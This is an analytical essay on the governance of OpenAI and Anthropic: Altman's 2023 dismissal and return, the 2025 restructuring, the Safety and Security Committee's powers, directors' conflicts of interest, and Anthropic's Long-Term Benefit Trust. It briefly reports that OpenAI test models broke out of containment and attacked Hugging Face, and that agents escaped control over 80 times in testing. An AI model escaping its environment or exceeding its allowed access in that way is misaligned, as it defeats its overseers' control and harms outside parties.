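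OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. Spread evenly over 700 people, that is roughly $36 million each, although the real shares would have been very unequal. Microsoft could also have withstood OpenAI's failure, up to a point, since Nadella had said on the day of the dismissal that its agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need" for its own products.

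The employees' wealth depended on OpenAI surviving or on Microsoft replacing what they lost. The share sale could go ahead if Altman came back, and Microsoft might match their equity if he didn't. The worst financial outcome was to stay under a third chief executive while colleagues left, so signing was in the employees' interest whatever they thought of Altman. Many surely also believed in him, and the record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

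The board explained the dismissal in one sentence. Employees who might have accepted the decision had nothing to weigh against the risk to their company. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Nadella testified that he never received one either. Sutskever had misjudged how employees would react and had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

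The independent directors had no equity to lose, so the staff's threat to leave put pressure on them through its effect on the mission. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her position is defensible in principle, since a charity for safe AI need not preserve a company that it believes has become unsafe. But most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders and whose chief executive had just hired Altman. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were not among them. He testified at the trial that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

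The directors kept formal control throughout, but operational control passed to Altman's supporters, who had no votes on the board but had made removing him more harmful. The directors could still bargain with their votes because Altman needed the old board to appoint the new one. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman stayed off it until March 2024, and Altman accepted Summers even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered that "too risky". Altman wrote to the Microsoft executives about the proposed terms: "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

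### The review by WilmerHale

The law firm WilmerHale produced the first detailed account of the dismissal after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. The public has only the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024. The summary is unsworn and OpenAI had an interest in its contents, but not all of its findings favor Altman.

WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. The directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. They acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry, or giving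 Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last two findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it does not have to. Neither settles whether Altman misled the directors. The finding that the directors made no full inquiry casts some doubt on their claim to have followed a "deliberative review process", although WilmerHale considered the statement accurate.

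After the review, the new board unanimously declared Altman and Brockman the right leaders for OpenAI and returned Altman to the board. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason to want to see the full report. But Sutskever, who had more cause than most to object, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence.

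### The sworn evidence against Altman

The former directors and executives gave their accounts under oath in depositions and at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. The court never decided whom to believe, because it dismissed the case as filed too late. The evidence is also selective, since each side's lawyers chose which documents and recordings to use.

Sutskever supplied the most detail, in a 52-page memo he wrote at the independent directors' request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining the company's executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

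OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo's sources with Sutskever. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo alleged that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never checked with Lightcap. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the review had taken place. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." Lightcap and Kwon both signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

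Sutskever did not retract the accusation. He said that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he also testified from his own experience that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. At the trial he defended the dismissal, saying that a company whose executives lack correct information is not well placed to reach "any grand goal". He also criticized the board for inexperience, haste and reliance on poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

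Toner testified that the directors had no single reason for dismissing Altman. They spoke of "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley described repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's conduct, and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She worried that the nonprofit board was losing its oversight of the company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

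The directors may have thought that no particular product was dangerous, but doubted that they would hear about it if one were. That would reconcile McCauley's testimony with WilmerHale's finding that the decision had nothing to do with safety. Musk's lawyers made a similar point through a paid expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He testified that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and should not tolerate one who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that the facts alleged by Musk's lawyers were true.

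Murati's testimony supports both sides. She testified that Altman undermined her, was at times deceptive, and said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she wanted him to remain chief executive because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

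The agreement among the four witnesses is less persuasive because much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, and part of the directors' evidence came from Sutskever. But each of the four also described some of their own dealings with Altman. Murati and Sutskever have since founded competing AI companies, which might bias their accounts. However, Sutskever also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock when he testified, so discrediting its chief executive could have cost him a great deal of money.

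### Altman's answer

Altman denied the accusations under oath. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, in testimony quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He regretted the "misunderstandings" and said his only aim had been to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity. When Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had called Altman deceptive, Altman said he disagreed with them. He attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, which is close to WilmerHale's wording. He also said he had disclosed his conflicts of interest from investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, and had recused himself where appropriate.

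Altman testified that he was angry and hurt and did not at first want to return. He changed his mind because he loved the mission and what the company had built, and was "willing to run back into the burning building to try to save it". His conditions included replacing the old board with a stable one that "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. He also said he came back at the old board's invitation.

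Taylor, who is best placed to say how Altman has treated a board since then, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". He gave the example of a deal with Reddit, which Altman recused himself from approving because he owned Reddit shares. Taylor's testimony is evidence about the later period, but it is weaker evidence about 2023, because by then Altman had seen what could happen when directors stopped trusting him.

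Nadella supported Altman but did not vouch for his candor. He called the old board's conduct "amateur city" and suspected that there had been "some jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Hiring the staff was meant to keep them from going to Google or another competitor, and he had said in his deposition that it was "definitely not my preferred thing". On the texts about directors, he testified that Altman had asked for suggestions and that the board was free to ignore them. That was legally true, but the directors were being asked to repair a relationship with the company that supplied OpenAI's money and computing, so a strong objection from Microsoft would have been hard to ignore.

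### A weak structure or a poor use of it

The directors can be faulted for how they used their power. They relied on secondhand evidence, did not hear Altman's side and surprised their largest investor. Even Sutskever thought the process was rushed. If the board had interviewed the people named in the memo, it could have given Nadella and the staff specific findings, or might have discovered that some of the accusations were wrong.

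The directors had a reason for secrecy. Altman had far more influence inside the company than they did, and one change in the board's membership could end their majority. Interviewing his executives would probably have alerted him. But the directors no longer needed surprise after noon on Friday, and they still gave no details as the staff organized against them, so employees had to decide whether to sign without that information. Perhaps the directors were following legal advice or protecting Murati, the source of most of the screenshots.

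The decision might have been reversed even if the board had handled it better. Murati knew the complaints better than almost anyone and had supplied most of the evidence, yet she wanted Altman to stay. If she did not think the evidence justified removing him, publishing it might not have persuaded hundreds of colleagues with shares to sell. It would probably have persuaded some of them, though. Murati also said she feared the company would collapse, and a slower, better explained dismissal would have made that less likely.

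Nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the board settled before any mass departure. Signing a letter did not commit employees to leaving, and Microsoft did not want to spend $25 billion on a team whose work it could already use. If the directors had waited a week, a third of the staff might have stayed, or everyone might have left.

The board's mistakes best explain why the opposition was almost unanimous, but OpenAI's structure explains why that opposition could defeat the board's legal right to dismiss the chief executive. Since 2019 OpenAI had paid its staff in equity and depended on one company for most of its money and computing, and the directors who held the power of dismissal controlled neither. When the board of an ordinary company removes a popular chief executive, it can hope for support from its shareholders. OpenAI's directors were supposed to represent humanity,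 so they had no comparable group that could supply money or persuade engineers to stay.

The outcome also made it harder for later directors to threaten Altman with a second dismissal, because they know what happened to the directors who дismissed him the first time. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out that Altman sat on the board that oversees the chief executive, and asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

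## How OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled the company since 2025

After Altman's return, the nonprofit could still legally dismiss a chief executive. In 2024, however, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in late October 2025 it completed the restructuring that created the present OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

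### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above the caps for a 26% stake in OpenAI Group (a stake then worth about $130 billion) and rights to further shares. OpenAI has described those rights as a warrant that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Investors' returns are no longer capped.

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much the company is eventually worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If the company ended up worth $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms, whereas 26% of the shares would be worth $208 billion. If it ended up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms, but its 26% would be worth $2.6 trillion. The two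 arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. Ignoring the warrant and any later share issues, the nonprofit does better under the new terms unless the company becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for. Not For Private Gain (2026) likewise says in its September review of the restructuring that the nonprofit has money to spend sooner, but that nothing now limits investors' influence if OpenAI becomes exceptionally powerful. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to help judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, but the announcement of the result gives no valuation.

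The nonprofit also lost some of its control over the business. Before the restructuring, a single board governed everything and owed its duty to the mission. OpenAI Group now has its own board. On most questions, including prices, products, hiring and fundraising, that board must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the board of any public benefit corporation must. The Foundation can influence those decisions mainly by choosing the board's directors.

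The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock). The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds its shares. Even if someone else removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The nonprofit kept this power through a large fundraising round in 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The round eventually reached $122 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that, if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. The new investors did not gain a right to appoint directors. OpenAI's best argument for the structure is that the company raised this much while the nonprofit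 kept formal control.

### The states' conditions

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the nonprofit. Attorney General Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes. Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" on much the same terms. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

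That assurance rests mostly on a clause that OpenAI Group's charter must contain, which requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For example, a board might have a week to decide on a launch after an unexplained test result. At another public benefit corporation, the directors could weigh the danger against the customers they would lose by waiting. OpenAI Group's directors could not do this if they treated the result as a safety issue.

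The clause limits the directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful rival, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The director may use that argument to support a launch because it concerns the mission. The clause would have more effect if somebody wrote down a purely commercial reason. An email urging directors to ignore a test result so that the company could meet its quarterly sales target would be evidence of a breach at OpenAI Group. At a company whose board is supposed to balance several interests, the same email might only show that the board had considered one of them.

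Ebrahim, the management professor who compared OpenAI's tax filings, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. The clause partly answers this objection by giving safety decisions their own rule. But the rule refers directors back to a mission that doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so Ebrahim is right that a court would have little to judge their decision against. Courts also do not appear to have ruled on whether a charter can suspend the balancing duty in section 365. The memorandum relies on another part of Delaware law, section 141(a), which lets a company's charter alter its board's usual powers.

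The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, gives the nonprofit more direct power. Its remit covers the development and release of models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would allow it. The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

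The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring. The condition is a sensible response to what happened in 2022, when nonprofit directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. It entitles Kolter to the safety information the company's board receives, but not to anything managers withhold from that board.

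A further set of conditions protects the structure itself. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote for directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

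The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before a change to the company's mission, a change of control, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The attorney general cannot veto a change, but could use the 21 days to go to court or try to persuade the Foundation to drop it.

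The states are therefore notified before OpenAI rewrites its charter, but not before it releases a model. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, but not permission.

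### The Safety and Security Committee in practice

Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, a release was delayed because the committee asked for more information before its final review. He testified that there had been no pushback.

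Asking for more data is a good strategy for part-time directors, who are much like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes doesn't include the names of the models, the risks that worried the committee, or the dates and length of the delays. The committee has had its present authority since September 2024, so both formal delays could have come before the restructuring.

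Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because the delays disrupted their plans very little. Three more days of testing is easy to grant, but a two-month delay while a rival launches would test the committee's authority much more. There is no public record of the committee imposing a delay like that.

A review before release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's remit covers development, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had heard about earlier failures to contain the models or, if it had, what it did. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

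Much depends on whether the committee has staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced are for grants and general operations. As of September 2026, it had no chief executive.

The legal structure does not explain why the committee has no disclosed staff. The company must supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the people, research access and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So either the Foundation has not asked for staff to support the committee, or it has them and hasn't said so. Employees borrowed from the company would not be ideal, because their careers would depend on the managers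 they were checking, but the Foundation could also hire its own.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible explanation in his testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain points to a worrying gap between this description and the commitments OpenAI made to the states. The question was about research, and a nonprofit can oversee a laboratory without running one, but Taylor's answer also assigned the job of ensuring safety to the company. If the rest of the board shares his view of the Foundation, it has little reason to see the committee's lack of staff as a problem.

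### Two boards with nearly the same members

At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The states gave OpenAI a year to add at least one more such director. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards, so neither met the requirement. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's.

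The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum and suggests that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's motive is hard to establish, but the appointment may matter regardless, because one of the two directors with no duty to OpenAI Group's investors is now someone who can judge technical safety evidence without relying on the company's managers to interpret it.

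But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Suppose OpenAI Group's directors unanimously approve a sale of assets that needs the Foundation's consent. The same nine people then vote on it again as directors of the Foundation, this time with a duty only to the charity. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of the nine to change their votes to form a majority against the sale. A conscientious director could do so, since the two roles carry different duties, but people are usually reluctant to overrule a decision they have just made.

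The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors. To remove a majority of them, at least some of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves or close colleagues. The SSC can act against the company's wishes, but the Foundation's board decides how much authority the committee has. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee's other members were Adam D'Angelo, the former general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, all of whom now sit on both boards.

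Sharing directors has a benefit, because a separate nonprofit board would know less about the company, and the events of 2023 showed how damaging that can be. OpenAI had only one board before 2025, so the overlap did not replace an existing independent check. But most of the nonprofit's directors now have a second legal duty, which includes shareholders' financial interests. The states' remedy is annual training on how the two duties differ. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the charity first.

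### Directors' outside interests

OpenAI promised the states that a majority of OpenAI Group's directors would be independent, but the board itself decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's judgment. OpenAI easily meets a test based on employment, because Altman is the only director who works for the company, but a test based on business ties would be much harder to pass. Not For Private Gain counted such ties for six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined, and *OpenAI Report Card* adds details from documents in Musk's lawsuit.

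| Director | Outside interest | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | More than $2 billion of stakes in about nine companies, including Helion Energy and the chipmaker Cerebras | The companies do business with OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which makes customer service chatbots | Sierra builds on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora and owns shares in Cerebras | Quora's chatbot service is a major customer; Cerebras is a supplier |
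| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Leads Global Infrastructure Partners | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY | Customer |

BNY would lose little if OpenAI delayed a model for two months, so Vince's position probably matters only when the board discusses contracts with customers. The investments are more of a concern because their value can depend directly on OpenAI's decisions. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after OpenAI's agreement with California. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion power company in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. If a contract raised Helion's value by 10%, he would gain about $170 million.

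*OpenAI Report Card* describes these transactions as "a pattern of self-dealing". That goes further than the evidence it lists, which shows that directors had an interest in both sides of a deal but not that they approved it or that OpenAI paid too much. Altman says he disclosed his interests and recused himself, which would answer the charge if true. The minutes of the relevant meetings could show whether he did, but neither the minutes nor OpenAI's conflict of interest policy is public.

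Recusal also removes only a person's vote. The employees who compare suppliers and negotiate prices still work for Altman, and they may know which companies he owns shares in. To be sure about the Helion talks, the board would need someone who doesn't work under Altman to check the terms. A US House committee is investigating Altman's business interests, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

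### The Foundation's money

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

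The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because it received its shares only in late October. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its holdings. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which for the Foundation would be more than $9 billion. Not For Private Gain uses that rate as a benchmark and finds the pace surprisingly slow for an organization whose leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI, at least internally, before the end of the year.

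It is reasonable for a new charity to give slowly in its first year, because it can't responsibly give away billions before it has hired people to choose the grants, and shares in a private company are harder to sell than listed ones. These reasons will become less convincing with time, especially as the Foundation could sell ordinary shares without losing control of the company.

The OpenAI Foundation lists life sciences and AI resilience (work on reducing AI's risks) among its three initial programs. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience program, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced health and science grantmaker, leads the life sciences program. Not For Private Gain describes both appointments as good and both areas as fitting the mission.

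Many of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has announced so far are small and local. It awarded $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, for community services, the arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). The recipients may spend the money as they see fit and do not have to use OpenAI's products. These terms address the obvious suspicion that the charity would be buying customers for the company.

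In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to have contributed through their businesses, so the Foundation may have paid for something that OpenAI Group would otherwise have funded. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, but has not made clear whether its own contribution would come from the Foundation's shares.

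The Foundation's wealth may also affect how it uses its control. In 2023, the independent directors had no money at stake, and the charity had no immediate financial stake either. Now the value of almost everything the Foundation owns depends on the value of OpenAI. If the SSC halted an important release and the company lost a tenth of its value, the Foundation would lose about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025.

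OpenAI counts this as an advantage because commercial success pays for the charity's work, and in most situations it is. But in a safety decision, a director could easily see the charity's future grants as a reason to release the model. The rule against considering shareholders' financial interests should exclude that argument, since the Foundation is a shareholder. A director could reply that money for curing diseases is part of the mission, and the memorandum does not settle which reading is correct.

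### Checking compliance from outside

Not For Private Gain's review is the most thorough public assessment of whether OpenAI has kept its promises. The group considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it finds no clear breach of the 20 commitments it reviewed. It rates five as compliant, including the SSC's power to halt releases and the nonprofit's control through Class N shares, and presumes compliance with eight more. It rates three as "potentially noncompliant": the requirement to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the independence of most directors. It finds that OpenAI partly complies with its promise to protect teenagers and other users, and it lists the other three commitments as uncertain or not yet due.

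The eight presumptions are weak evidence for or against OpenAI. OpenAI has promised, for example, that members of the Foundation's board will be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. There is no public sign that they have failed to do so, but there wouldn't be one if they had. The public also can't check the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. California was to receive a copy, but the public has not seen it and does not know what it counts as a safety or security matter. Not For Private Gain had earlier noted that the term includes all of the committee's own decisions. The term may or may not cover OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, and nobody has disclosed whether the committee reviewed it.

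The rating on safety decisions shows how hard it is to judge such a promise from outside. Not For Private Gain infers a possible breach from the Hugging Face incident and the warning signs before it. The incident is evidence of a breach because a serious accident is more likely at a company that lets commercial pressure influence its safety decisions. But people who care only about the mission can also make a mistake that leads to an accident, and other developers' models have also gained access to outside systems during tests. To tell whether commercial pressure played a part, one would need to know what the directors and managers discussed before the incident.

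The annual public report that OpenAI promised the states could supply some of this information. None had appeared by September 2026, and there was no sign of one by early December, more than a month after the first anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain expected it around late October. The memorandum does not set a date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year or later. But a promise of annual reports suggests that the first would come within twelve months.

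OpenAI also chooses what to measure, so a collection of stories about useful products might technically be enough. Not For Private Gain has asked for more, including when the SSC delayed a model, what staff the SSC has, and how managers told it about safety incidents. The group has also asked how OpenAI would carry out its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The states required OpenAI Group to publish the charter, but OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards that promise. Not For Private Gain has also asked for confirmation that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contract would survive a share listing. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns* (Revell, 2026).

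On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta, one of the officials who approved the structure, sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. This approach is probably easier, because showing that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards does not require proving what its directors were thinking when they made a safety decision.

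The complaint also gives some idea of how well OpenAI's promise of "timely information" to Bonta's office has worked. It accuses the company of having "thwarted" his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. These are the state's allegations. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

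Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties would be trivial for a charity with $167 billion unless the court counted a very large number of violations. It may matter more that the Foundation is itself a defendant. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand documents and testimony about what the SSC knew before the attack and what it did. The 2025 conditions do not require OpenAI to publish either.

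## How Anthropic divides control between a trust, its founders and its staff

Anthropic has no parent charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's directors, and seven of the company's founders have held a majority of the general shareholder vote since the listing in November 2026. Staff have a say over one board seat, and the director who holds it could settle a dispute between the trust and the founders.

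### The design of the trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers for the design, explain the founders' reasons in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that the law did not yet restrain its developers as it restrains the makers of other dangerous technologies. They also believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. They therefore wanted a structure that committed the company to its mission and still let investors make money.

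The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves an aim. Most trusts serve particular people, such as someone's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT's trustees must see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects, which is also the company's own purpose. They have no duty to put safety first. Under the original terms, the company can enforce the trust in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The terms do not give that right to members of the public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit.

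The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which elects directors. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. The board has since grown to seven, and according to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. The trust's 2023 rules required them to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, and they must now notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Management can therefore argue against a candidate but has no vote.

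Morley and colleagues write that trustees can also request any information or company resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a description of the company's charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares.

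Advance notice gives the trust time to act, but the trust must act through directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if "stop" means persuading directors or replacing them. If Anthropic were a week from launching a model with an unexplained test result, the trustees could advise the board to wait and threaten to remove directors who disagreed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could order the delay itself.

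### Trustees and directors so far

Two of the first five trustees, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, worked on AI risk. The other three came from global health charities and the effective altruism movement. Of the five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah is still a trustee. Christiano left in 2024 for a government post and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

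Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. Stubbs joined in October, just before the listing. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

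The trust has put four people on Anthropic's board. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, was the first, followed by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In 2026 the trust added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who later worked in the first Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The remaining directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

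Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by late October. The trust could elect four of seven directors, but its appointees were three of the six serving. They had also been three of six before Narasimhan joined in mid-April, so they outnumbered the other directors for a few weeks at most. The vacancy mattered because, as loops points out, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

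### The listing and the five classes of shares

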